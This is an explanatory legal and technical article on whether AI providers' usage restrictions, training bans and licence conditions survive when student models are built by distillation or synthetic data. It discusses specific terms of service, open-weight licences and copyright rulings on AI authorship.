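# Can usage restrictions on AI models survive distillation and synthetic data generation?

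## Distillation, synthetic data and the restrictions attached to models

Distillation trains one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers use it to get much of a large model's ability into one that is smaller and cheaper to run. Most companies that offer large models make customers agree to conditions, such as not using the model for fraud or weapons work and, often, not training competing models on its outputs. But a student can be trained without copying the teacher's code or numerical weights, so it is not obvious that the conditions still apply to the student, or to whoever ends up holding it.

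In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation a legitimate technique but accused six Chinese companies of using it in breach of American developers' terms.

### Learning from answers

A language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and software that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, which lets other programs send prompts and receive answers.

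Distillation needs only API access to the teacher. The student's developer puts together a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves each answer with its prompt. She then removes the pairs whose answers are wrong, garbled or off the subject (for mathematics and code, a program can do much of the checking) and trains the student on the rest. The student is usually a model that has already learned general language from a large body of text. The new training adjusts its weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's answer when given one of the prompts, and the only thing it uses from the teacher is the text of those answers. If *x* is a prompt and *y* the teacher's answer, training looks for the weights θ that minimize the sum of −log p<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) over all the pairs, where p<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives to *y*.

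Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, ran this procedure on the open-weight Qwen and Llama families, treating the teachers' weights as unavailable. The 5,000 prompts ranged from coding and summarising to requests near the edge of what a model should answer, and Hasan held some of them back for testing. After training, the Qwen student's answers were closer in meaning to its teacher's, with an average similarity of 0.862 instead of 0.788. The Llama student improved from 0.814 to 0.874. Hasan also had a judge model guess which of two answers came from the teacher. For Qwen, the judge's advantage over random guessing fell from 0.158 to 0.081, or from roughly 66 per cent correct to 58. The gain was modest, since the students were fairly close to their teachers to begin with, but it took fewer than 5,000 answers.

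Distillation is older than chatbots. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on distilling web-browsing agents, traces it to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, and the version that trains on whole generated texts to Kim and Rush in 2016. In the classical form, the student's developer could see both the teacher's text and the probability the teacher computed for every possible next word. If the teacher gave "car" 60 per cent and "vehicle" 30, the developer could train the student to reproduce both figures. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this white-box distillation, and uses the term black-box distillation for cases where the developer sees only that the teacher wrote "car". *SODA* (2026) notes that outsiders get only generated text from closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Disputes about terms of use mostly concern black-box distillation.

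A teacher's answers can provide several kinds of training material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes people drawing out a teacher's step-by-step reasoning, asking it to correct reasoning they supply, or having it grade other models' work and explain its grades. The brief also distinguishes authorised distillation, which a company does with its own models or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, which often breaches the teacher's terms, though both can use the same technique.

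Synthetic data is a broader term than distillation and means any training data generated by a model, whether or not the aim is to imitate that model. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a legal study of whether such terms are enforceable, list several uses: labelling data, writing artificial textbooks, and filtering or rewriting text to make it more suitable for training. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* likewise treats distillation and synthetic-data training as overlapping but not interchangeable. The distinction can affect whether a restriction applies. Suppose a developer has a model generate ten thousand arithmetic exercises as training data, with no wish to clone the model. A term against training on outputs may still cover this, while a term against replicating the model probably would not.

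### Starting from the teacher's own weights

Fine-tuning a teacher differs from black-box distillation in whose weights the developer starts from, although engineers also use "fine-tuning" for training a student on a teacher's answers. To fine-tune the teacher, she needs a copy of its weights, and she ends up with an altered version of them. In black-box distillation, she starts from her own weights or a third party's, and neither copies nor alters the teacher's.

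Copyright restricts copying, so this difference matters a good deal. Someone who downloads and alters the teacher's weights has certainly copied them. If copyright protects weights at all, which Henderson and Lemley doubt, that person needs the owner's permission and must accept its conditions. They have probably also clicked through a licence to download the weights. In distillation, the student learns patterns of behaviour from text and, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains, nobody copies files, source code or weights.

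A model can be built from one model's weights and trained on another's outputs. In 2023 researchers at Stanford made a small model called Alpaca by training Meta's Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. Meta's licence came with the Llama weights, while OpenAI's terms came with the account used to generate the answers. A lawyer looking at Alpaca therefore has to trace the two sets of terms separately, and only Meta's involve a copy of the weights.

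### Three restrictions and two legal instruments

Developers impose three kinds of conditions. The first is acceptable-use terms, which forbid harmful uses. Henderson and Lemley found terms that banned, among other things, illegal activity, promoting violence, invading privacy, impersonating real people and academic dishonesty. Such terms are common among closed models but less so among open-weight ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of models are under custom licences with acceptable-use components. Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy, account for another 3.4 per cent.

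Training bans forbid customers to train other models on the outputs, or at least competing ones.

The third group consists of duties to keep safeguards in place. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, imposes such a duty through private contracts. As Henderson and Lemley describe it, the Act requires providers to put hidden, traceable markings in generated content. A provider that licenses its system must contractually require the licensee to keep the marking function working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled it.

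Training a student model raises a different problem for each kind of restriction. If the terms ban such training, the breach is complete when training ends, and the open question is whether it has any consequences for the finished model. With acceptable-use terms, the training may be innocent, but a user of the student who has never heard of the teacher may commit fraud a year later. A student may also lack the teacher's safeguards even though nobody disabled them. For instance, if the provider's software adds a marking after the teacher has written its answers, a student trained on those answers does not include that software.

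Developers can impose these restrictions through a copyright licence or a contract. A copyright licence permits copying subject to conditions, and someone who copies in breach of a condition has no permission and may be infringing. Henderson and Lemley point out that this works only for limits tied directly to the copyright grant. Courts treat other terms in a licence as covenants, or promises, and breaking one gives the owner only a contract claim. Customers usually enter into a contract by accepting terms of service when they open an account.

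A case about telephone listings shows the difference between copyright and contract. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 directories. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer edition, whose licence forbade commercial use, and sold the listings online. In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, Easterbrook (1996), writing for a US appeals court, assumed that copyright did not protect the database but enforced the licence as a contract. A copyright is "a right against the world", the judge wrote, whereas contracts "generally affect only their parties". The licence would therefore not bind someone who found the discs on the street, although copyright would still limit what the finder could do with the search program on them.

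The conditions of a copyright licence don't apply to uses that the law already allows without the owner's permission. *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025), a primer from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the CC licences, concludes that copyright law often permits AI training and that CC conditions therefore have limited application to it.

### One set of answers, three students

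Suppose that a provider offers a closed model under terms that contain all three restrictions. A customer accepts the terms and generates 50,000 answers.

- In case 1, she trains a student on the answers herself.
- In case 2, she posts the answers online. A downloader who has accepted nothing trains the student.
- In case 3, one of those students is already in use, and a second developer trains a further model on its outputs. This developer has never dealt with the provider and may never have seen any of the 50,000 answers.

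The downloader in case 2 and the developer in case 3 never agreed to the terms, which puts them in much the same position as the person who finds ProCD's discs on the street. Many people are in this position because model-written datasets circulate freely, and people translate, merge and relabel them.

The Tamil language model described in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) was trained partly on a Tamil version of the Alpaca data. That dataset's page lists its licence as the GPL, which is open-source, but Stanford had released the original data for non-commercial use only, and the answers in it came from OpenAI's model. Agaram's developers published their weights under Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use. They hold that training on a dataset neither copies nor adapts it, but they say the law has not settled the point.

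By contrast, the Japanese project LLM-jp generates no training data with GPT, Claude or Llama models, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), because their terms conflict with its plans for open release or leave it unclear whether they allow it. It also rejects datasets that other people made with such models, even when the dataset has a permissive licence. So a training ban can change the conduct of people who never agreed to it, though LLM-jp's caution doesn't show whether any court would have held the project to the ban.

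### Two meanings of "survive"

A restriction survives legally in a student if at least one person who holds, uses or distributes that student has an enforceable duty to observe it, and the duty derives from the teacher's terms. The second condition excludes duties that come from ordinary law. For example, someone who uses the student to commit fraud breaks the law, but this would be true even if the teacher had come with no terms.

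Behavioural survival means that the student model still refuses what the teacher refused. One can test for it by sending both models the same forbidden requests and comparing the answers. The result depends on what the student saw in training, not on any contract. If all 50,000 prompts were mathematics problems, the answers contain no refusals for the student to learn from, and any caution it shows must come from somewhere else. Hasan warns that a student can match the content of a teacher's answers while differing in when it refuses, or can give the same medical answer but leave out the cautions. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that capabilities can pass to a student without the safety measures, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) said that distillation can strip away guardrails.

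Contractual obligations and trained refusals can each survive without the other. The downloader in case 2 might owe the provider nothing, even though their student model refuses every request for weapons advice. The customer in case 1 might be in clear breach of contract but have a student model that refuses nothing.

Legal survival depends on four tests, and a restriction that fails any one of them does not survive in law.

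1. **The wording covers the student.** A rule about how customers may use "the service" does not, read naturally, govern the use of some other model. Some drafters have tried to close this gap: the *Output derivatives clause*, from a draft licence under discussion at the Open Source Initiative, creates a category of "Extracted Models" for models built from outputs.

2. **A right or a contract binds the person who holds the student.** In case 1 the customer's own contract may do this. In cases 2 and 3 there is no contract with the provider, and Henderson and Lemley say that terms of service do not "run with" a model's output as it passes from hand to hand. The provider would need a right good against strangers, and copyright is the obvious candidate. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, finds it unlikely that distillation infringes copyright under existing US law.

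3. **Someone can prove the lineage.** The provider in case 1 may have a log of 50,000 requests from one account, which is a start, though a log of requests is not proof of what the customer did with the answers. In case 2 the log points to the wrong person. In case 3 the provider's records show nothing of the later developer's requests, since those went to the student. A participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, an Open Source Initiative forum thread, doubted for this reason that a clause on distilled models would deter many people even if it were valid.

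4. **A remedy reaches the student.** Closing the customer's account stops further questions but does nothing to a model she has already trained. Damages would compensate the provider and leave the student running. To affect the student itself, a court would have to order its holder to stop using or distributing it, or to observe the restriction from then on, and copies that other people have already downloaded may be beyond the reach of that order. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, they knew of no model creator that had sought either damages or an injunction to enforce such terms; account suspensions were as far as anyone had gone.

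## What licences and terms of service say about training on outputs

Whether a restriction's wording covers a student model depends on who developed its teacher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid their customers to train competing models on outputs. Meta allows training on Llama's outputs if the new model's name begins with "Llama". The OpenRAIL licences and Google's earlier terms for its Gemma models count a distilled model as a derivative of its teacher, so the teacher's use restrictions apply to it. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that puts no conditions on outputs.

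### Bans on training competing models

In March 2023 OpenAI (2023) already barred customers from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". That month, Stanford released Alpaca, a small Llama model trained on answers from an OpenAI model. Stanford limited Alpaca to non-commercial use, citing this clause, the licence on Meta's weights and the model's inadequate safety measures. The limit doesn't match the clause very well, because a free model can compete with OpenAI and a commercial one might not.

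The ban has barely changed. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, list it as an example of illegal, harmful or abusive activity, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain it too. But the 2026 terms apply the ban to "Output", which they define as what the service returns in response to the user's own input. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers explicitly excludes responses generated for other users from the customer's Output. Under a literal reading, an account holder who trains on answers that somebody else generated and posted has not used "Output". OpenAI could argue that this reading defeats the obvious purpose of the ban, and a court might agree, but the wording still gives the account holder a defence even though they accepted the terms.

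Anthropic and Google instead restrict use of their services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from accessing the services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in the version of March 2026, forbid using the services to develop models that compete with them, as well as attempting to extract or replicate the underlying models. Someone who trains on a downloaded file of outputs has not accessed either company's service. Anthropic partly covers this gap by forbidding customers from supporting a third party's attempt at the same conduct. A customer who generates answers at a rival's request to train its student model is plausibly in breach of that rule. The case is weaker against a customer who posts answers for general use without knowing who will train on them. In both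 cases, only the customer has agreed to the terms.

Google's general terms of service are broader. *Acceptable Use and Prohibited Conduct*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the July 2026 text as barring "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models". The ban applies whether or not the model competes with anything, so it would cover a spam filter. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) were similarly broad, so the API terms, which include a competition test, are the exception. ConductAtlas notes that the general terms don't define which AI-generated content they mean.

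Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines "compete", and Google offers only two of its own products as examples. The best clue is in OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, which makes two exceptions. A customer may use Output to build models that mainly classify or organise data, provided that she doesn't distribute them or offer them commercially, and she may use it to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. Hardly anyone would think that a private spam filter competes with ChatGPT. If OpenAI's lawyers thought it needed an exception, they probably read "compete" widely. (A new edition of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas.)

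The same companies tell customers that they own the outputs. OpenAI assigns to the user all its rights in the output, "if any", because it is doubtful whether anyone can own text written by a model. In the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), Google promises not to claim ownership of generated content. Anthropic agrees that the customer owns the outputs, but makes its assignment of rights "Subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". A customer who trains a competing model might therefore lose, or never receive, whatever rights Anthropic had to give, although Anthropic disclaims any such rights in the preceding sentence. The ban on training competing models doesn't depend on who owns the outputs, because people can make binding promises about things they own.

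Google's 2025 terms are stricter about answers that draw on Google Search. The customer may not train on these answers, or let end users or any third party do so, whether or not the resulting model competes.

Terms of service restrict customers' use of outputs more than providers' use. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six services, including DeepSeek's and Mistral's. All six restricted what users could put in or do with the outputs, while the providers kept broad rights to use both inputs and outputs. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, let the company train on users' conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic's commercial terms, by contrast, bar the company from training on its customers' content. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found terms attached to all 86 tools in its sample.

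OpenAI's business agreement lists the provisions that continue after termination, and the restrictions on use are not among them. A customer who saved 50,000 answers, closed her account and only then trained a student model on them could argue that the training ban no longer bound her. Anthropic's list also omits its use restrictions, but it adds any provision that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose", and a training ban might well qualify.

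The contracts can also limit the damages a provider recovers. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, with no exception for breach of the training ban. A customer who paid $40,000 for outputs in that period and built a successful rival would, on the face of it, owe at most $40,000 in damages. OpenAI's business agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the use restrictions, and lifts a similar cap for wilful misconduct, which would presumably cover deliberate distillation. Both companies keep the right to seek a court order against the customer, but neither agreement requires the customer to delete a student model that has already been trained.

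### Llama's naming rule

Meta replaced its ban on using Llama to improve other language models with a labelling requirement after about three months. The Llama 3 licence of 18 April 2024 forbade licensees to use the model, or its outputs, to improve any other large language model. The ban applied even to language models that did not compete with Meta's, such as a hobbyist's chatbot, but not to other kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a marked-up comparison of the two licences, shows that Meta deleted the ban when it released Llama 3.1 on 23 July.

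Under Llama 3's licence, anyone who used the model itself to build another model had to put "Llama 3" at the start of the new model's name. Llama 3.1's licence shortened the label to "Llama" and extended the requirement to people who use only the outputs. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) keeps this rule for anyone bound by the licence who uses Llama or its outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model", but only if they then distribute that model or make it available. Llama 4's licence, from April 2025, has the same rule.

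Llama's naming rule is broad enough to cover a developer who trains a model on arithmetic exercises generated by Llama, even if they never meant to imitate it. The licence sets no minimum share of training data, so a few thousand such exercises in a much larger training set would trigger the rule.

### A model trained on Llama outputs from a public dataset

Suppose a researcher accepts the Llama 3.2 licence, generates 200,000 answers and posts them online as a dataset. A developer downloads the dataset, trains a model on it starting from random weights, and publishes the model. Three duties in the licence might apply to this model, covering its name, notices and acceptable use.

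These obligations bind only parties to the licence. A person becomes a party by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing "any portion or element of the Llama Materials", which Meta defines as the models, weights, code and documentation that it distributes. The answers in the dataset are probably not an "element" of the Llama Materials, because the licence repeatedly mentions the materials and their outputs as separate things. On that reading, a developer who has only downloaded the dataset owes nothing under the licence.

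The result changes if the developer once accepted the Llama 3.2 licence for an unrelated project. The licence's naming rule covers "any outputs or results of the Llama Materials" and, unlike OpenAI's definition, doesn't require that the licensee generated them. If two developers trained identical models on the same downloaded dataset, only the one who had already accepted the licence would have to include "Llama" in her model's name.

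| Duty in the Llama 3.2 licence | Researcher who made the dataset | Developer who never accepted the licence | Developer who accepted it for another project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the model's name with "Llama" | No, because she trained no model | No | Yes, if she distributes the model or makes it available |
| Supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama" | Only if the dataset is a derivative work | No | Only if the student is a derivative work |
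| Keep Meta's copyright notice | No, because she distributed no copy of Llama | No | No, because the student is not a copy of Llama |
| Follow the acceptable-use policy | Yes, when she runs Llama | No | Only when she runs Llama itself |

The second row depends on copyright law, because the licence doesn't define "derivative works". Under Llama 3, the duty to supply the licence and display the badge also applied to any product or service, including another AI model, that "uses" the Llama Materials. Since Llama 3.1, the product or service has to contain them, and a student model trained from scratch contains none of Llama's weights.

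The last row matters most for harmful uses. Meta requires that "Your use of the Llama Materials" comply with the acceptable-use policy, but running a student model is not use of the Llama Materials. So even a developer who must name her model after Llama has made no promise to Meta about how she or her users will use it. If Meta terminated her licence for a breach, she would have to delete Llama, but not the student.

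The licence also doesn't require the researcher to attach conditions to the outputs they publish. A developer who isn't bound by the licence might create a problem for herself if she puts "Llama" in her model's name to give credit, because Meta licenses its trademark only to people complying with the naming rule, and she isn't a licensee.

Each Llama licence covers only the outputs of its own release. A dataset might mix answers from Llama 3, which licensees may not use to improve other language models, with answers from Llama 3.2, which has no such ban. Unless the dataset's maker recorded which release produced each answer, a later developer who had accepted both licences could not tell which answers the ban covered.

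### Definitions that count a student as a derivative

The OpenRAIL licences are meant to carry use restrictions from one model to the next. They began in 2022 with BigScience, the research collaboration that built the open-weight model BLOOM. Under the OpenRAIL-M licence, a model's derivatives include any other model created by transferring patterns of the original's weights, parameters, activations or output so that the new model performs similarly. The definition expressly covers distillation and training on synthetic data. Google used almost the same definition in its earlier Gemma terms.

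OpenRAIL licences also have a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to put the use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the recipient and tell later users about them. If a company distils an OpenRAIL model that may not be used to give medical advice, it must impose the same ban on everyone who gets the student model, and they must impose it on anyone they pass it to. Unlike Meta's naming rule, this clause restricts what people do with the student.

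Small differences in wording can change what a licence covers. A draft licence discussed in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Distillation and OSS Licensing* defines "Derivative Materials" to include models made by transferring a teacher model's output patterns "in order to replicate, approximate, or otherwise achieve functional behavior" like the teacher's. As in OpenRAIL, the test is the developer's purpose. The definition would not cover a developer who uses a model to write arithmetic exercises for a very different kind of student model, though Llama's naming rule would. A developer who does want a clone could say that she only wanted good training data, and the licensor would have to show otherwise.

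The draft also covers only models that "You" created, alone or with others. A student model built by someone who never accepted the licence falls outside the definition, so it would not be a Derivative Material even if the person using it had accepted the licence. OpenRAIL's definition has no such limit.

Datasets are a weak point for both OpenRAIL and the earlier Gemma terms. Their flow-down clauses apply when someone passes on a model, and neither treats a model's answers themselves as a derivative, so a licensee can post 200,000 answers without attaching the use restrictions. Someone who trains on those answers may well produce a model that fits OpenRAIL's definition of a derivative without having seen the licence or been asked to accept it. The draft's defender on the forum conceded much the same about people who only call an API or scrape published outputs.

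### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative judges licences by the ten-point Open Source Definition. Point 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, and point 9 forbids restrictions on other software. A licence that bans weapons work fails point 6 whatever its terms on distillation, so OpenRAIL licences are not open source by this test. The forum debate was about a milder clause that would let anyone distil the model for any purpose but require people who distribute the student model to use the same licence. This would extend copyleft, the GPL's rule for derivative works, to models that may contain nothing copied from the teacher.

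The clause's defender argued that a pure same-licence rule doesn't obviously violate either point. On this view, the duty arises because the user downloaded the model, saw the licence and agreed to release one particular kind of new model on the same terms, so it doesn't matter whether copyright protects the outputs.

Another participant compared the clause to graphics software whose licence set conditions on every image made with it, and argued that since nobody would accept that licence as open source, nobody should accept similar conditions on a model's outputs. The defender answered that the graphics licence would control users' own creative work in general, whereas the distillation clause applies only to a model that depends technically and statistically on the licensed one. A later contributor thought that point 6 was probably satisfied but was less sure about point 9, since the student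 model learns behaviour and copies nothing directly.

The defender's distinction seems real, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the student model is also largely its developer's own work. The developer chose the prompts, paid for the training and may have supplied the starting weights, while the licensor contributed text that it may not own. However, point 9 literally covers only software distributed with the licensed program, and people usually distribute student models separately. The participants did not settle the matter.

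An open-source licence can't ban weapons work, so a clause that passed the test would require the student's developer to keep the model open but would not limit how it is used. The clause might even prevent her from adding a limit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that the GPL and other copyleft licences forbid extra restrictions on downstream works.

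### Free permission, and what recent releases use

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and stated that users may distil it to train other language models. The licence alone would probably have allowed this, but the statement removes any doubt. The licence's only condition is that copies or substantial portions of the software include the copyright and permission notice. A student model trained from scratch on R1's answers contains no portion of R1, so it doesn't need to include the notice. A participant in the forum thread pointed out that OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models, also sets no conditions on output.

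A licence that permits training on a teacher model's outputs doesn't cancel the terms on other material used to build the student, such as its starting weights. DeepSeek published smaller models made by training Llama and Qwen weights on R1's outputs. The MIT licence covers DeepSeek's contribution to these models, but the Llama versions are also subject to Meta's licence because they contain modified Llama weights.

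Among the large open-weight families, the trend has been towards fewer conditions:

- **Gemma.** Google replaced the custom terms with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence when it released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Earlier Gemma models keep the old terms.
- **Llama.** Llama 4 keeps the naming rule and the acceptable-use policy.
- **Qwen.** Alibaba mostly uses Apache 2.0. It has also published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions that accompany models on download sites) refer to it.
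- **Kimi.** Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. The added condition doesn't mention outputs.

Qwen's usage policy fits awkwardly with its Apache licence. The licence gives broad permission to use the model, and its full list of conditions on redistribution does not include obeying a usage policy. *Current Model Cards* concludes that such a licence leaves no room for downstream use limits and often overrides them. A developer who distils Qwen therefore has a good argument that the student model had no use restriction to inherit.

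### How often people pass the conditions on

*Current Model Cards* surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in January 2026. Permissive licences applied to 61.4 per cent, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 21.2 per cent had acceptable-use terms, and 15 per cent had no explicit licence. Most popular open-weight teacher models therefore have no use restriction to pass on.

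Developers often drop a model's licence conditions when they build applications with it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 audit by James Jewitt and colleagues, covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, developers removed restrictive clauses by putting the application under permissive terms. The audit counted licence labels, and some developers may have had good legal grounds for the change. But anyone who relied on the application's licence alone would not have learned of the restriction.

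Many developers neglect even very light licence duties. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit, followed 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and checked whether the required licence texts and copyright notices remained. It found that 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the required licence text. Of the models trained on datasets with proper notices, 27.6 per cent preserved those notices, and only 5.75 per cent of applications preserved the notices from models that had them. If so few developers keep a notice that takes almost no effort to keep, it seems unlikely that many would copy a page of use restrictions into their own contracts.

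Both audits could follow only links that developers had left visible. Distillation often leaves no visible link, because a student model's files need not mention the teacher. *Current Model Cards* found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form that they used synthetic data or distillation from another model. A later developer may therefore be unable to tell that there was a condition to pass on.

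## Who owns what a model writes

Someone who finds 50,000 model-written answers online has no contract with the provider whose model wrote them. The provider's restrictions might still reach that person through copyright, which binds people who have agreed to nothing. A short argument says that they can't:

1. A licence condition binds a stranger only if the licensor owns a copyright in the licensed material.
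2. Copyright requires a human author.
3. A model's raw output has no human author.
4. Therefore a licence condition on raw output binds no stranger.

This argument is strong in the United States but weaker in Britain and China, and it doesn't cover answers that a person has rewritten. Where it fails, the copyright usually belongs to the user or a third party, so the provider is rarely better off.

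The first premise holds because a stranger who doesn't need permission to copy a text can ignore the conditions attached to that permission. Henderson and Lemley say it would be bizarre for a dictionary's publisher to control how readers use the words they learn from it, because the publisher doesn't own the words.

### The human-author requirement

The main American authority for the second premise is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Computer scientist Stephen Thaler built an image generator called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register one of its pictures, naming the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and the courts upheld the refusal.

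The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", but the judges found that many of its provisions make sense only if authors are human. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. The court did not make any one of these a requirement for authorship. It also noted that the Copyright Office had adopted the human-author rule in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act.

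Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee, since the Copyright Act lets an employer be "considered the author" of what its employees create. The court answered that a human must still have created the work. A provider therefore can't claim copyright in a model's answers by treating the model as an employee.

The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended Thaler's case but was not a ruling on the merits, and *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that the Court could still take up the human-author requirement in another case. For now, lower-court decisions support the requirement. The D.C. Circuit cited a Seventh Circuit decision that authors must be human and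 Ninth Circuit decisions that strongly imply it.

After *Thaler*, a provider might still try to argue that it is the author of what its model writes because it built the model. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously, and only later argued that he was the author because he had built and used it. The court held that he had raised this argument too late. It added that the rule requires only a human author, who could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concludes that the requirement will have little practical effect, because applicants can name a person instead of the machine.

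The court did not decide whether that person could be one of the provider's engineers, who "created" the AI. The claim looks weak, because the engineers never saw the customer's question and had no particular answer in mind. Henderson and Lemley think that if anyone is an author of the output, it is probably the user.

### Whether prompting counts as authorship

The third premise depends on how much a user contributes by writing a prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, concludes that with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. The Office treats a prompt as instructions that convey ideas, and copyright protects only the expression of ideas.

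To illustrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat wearing glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified the weather, lighting and composition. The picture matched some of these instructions and left out others. Gemini also filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand on the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the output showed a very different cat.

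The Copyright Office's view is that revising a prompt many times doesn't make the user the output's author. It compares each revision to "re-rolling" the dice, and choosing the best result doesn't make the user its author either. The effort doesn't count because the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that copyright depends on originality, not hard work.

Some copyright scholars disagree, including Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, who told the Office that sufficiently detailed prompts should be enough. The Office accepts that its answer could change if future systems give users more control. But the scholars' argument applies poorly to distillation, because many distillation prompts are short questions. A customer who asks a model to explain why the sky is blue decides almost nothing about the wording of the answer.

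A federal court in Colorado is considering the question in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen generated a picture with Midjourney in 2022, altered it in Photoshop and tried to register copyright in the whole image. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government argues that Allen supplied ideas and chose the image he liked best, which does not make him the author of Midjourney's image, however much effort it took. The government says Allen could probably have registered his own changes if he had disclaimed the rest.

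The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, and the case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A win for Allen would damage the third premise, but it would make the person who wrote the prompts the author, so Midjourney would gain nothing.

### Answers that repeat somebody's text

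A model's answer can contain text that a human wrote. If a customer uploads her own short story and asks the model to rewrite it in the third person, the U.S. Copyright Office would protect whatever part of her writing is still perceptible. It took this approach to *Rose Enigma*, an image that the artist Kris Kashtanova made by giving an AI system a hand-drawn mask with roses. The registration covers the drawing as it appears in the image, but not the realistic lips, lighting and shadows that the system added.

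Models also sometimes memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them. A downloader who copies such a passage may infringe the copyright of the novelist or newspaper that published it. This gives the provider no claim, because most of the training text belongs to other people.

Henderson and Lemley describe one possible exception, in which a provider writes some training text itself, makes the model memorise it, and then attaches conditions to it as the owner. They consider this technically dubious and doubt that a provider would try it in court. The argument would also be awkward for OpenAI, which told the court in the *New York Times* case that such reproduction of training text was "highly anomalous". Even if the argument worked, it would cover only the memorised passages, so an answer to an ordinary maths question would remain free to copy.

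### Britain and China

British copyright law doesn't always require a human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, if a computer generates a work without one, the author is whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work, and protection lasts 50 years. For a chatbot's answer, that could be the user who asked the question or the provider that trained and ran the model. If it is the provider, the second premise fails in Britain, and the provider might have a right against strangers who copy the answers there.

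But the provider may already have assigned that right to the customer in its terms. Anthropic's assignment depends on compliance, so Anthropic might keep the right if the customer broke the training ban. That is about the best position a provider could hope for, but Anthropic's disclaimer of any rights in outputs weakens it.

The provision may not last. The UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026. According to IPKat's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, the government will keep section 9(3) under review but would prefer to remove it, probably while keeping protection possible for AI-assisted works. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* also reports that the government supports abolition. Artquest, which advises artists, says the government has deferred the change while it monitors how the provision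 is used.

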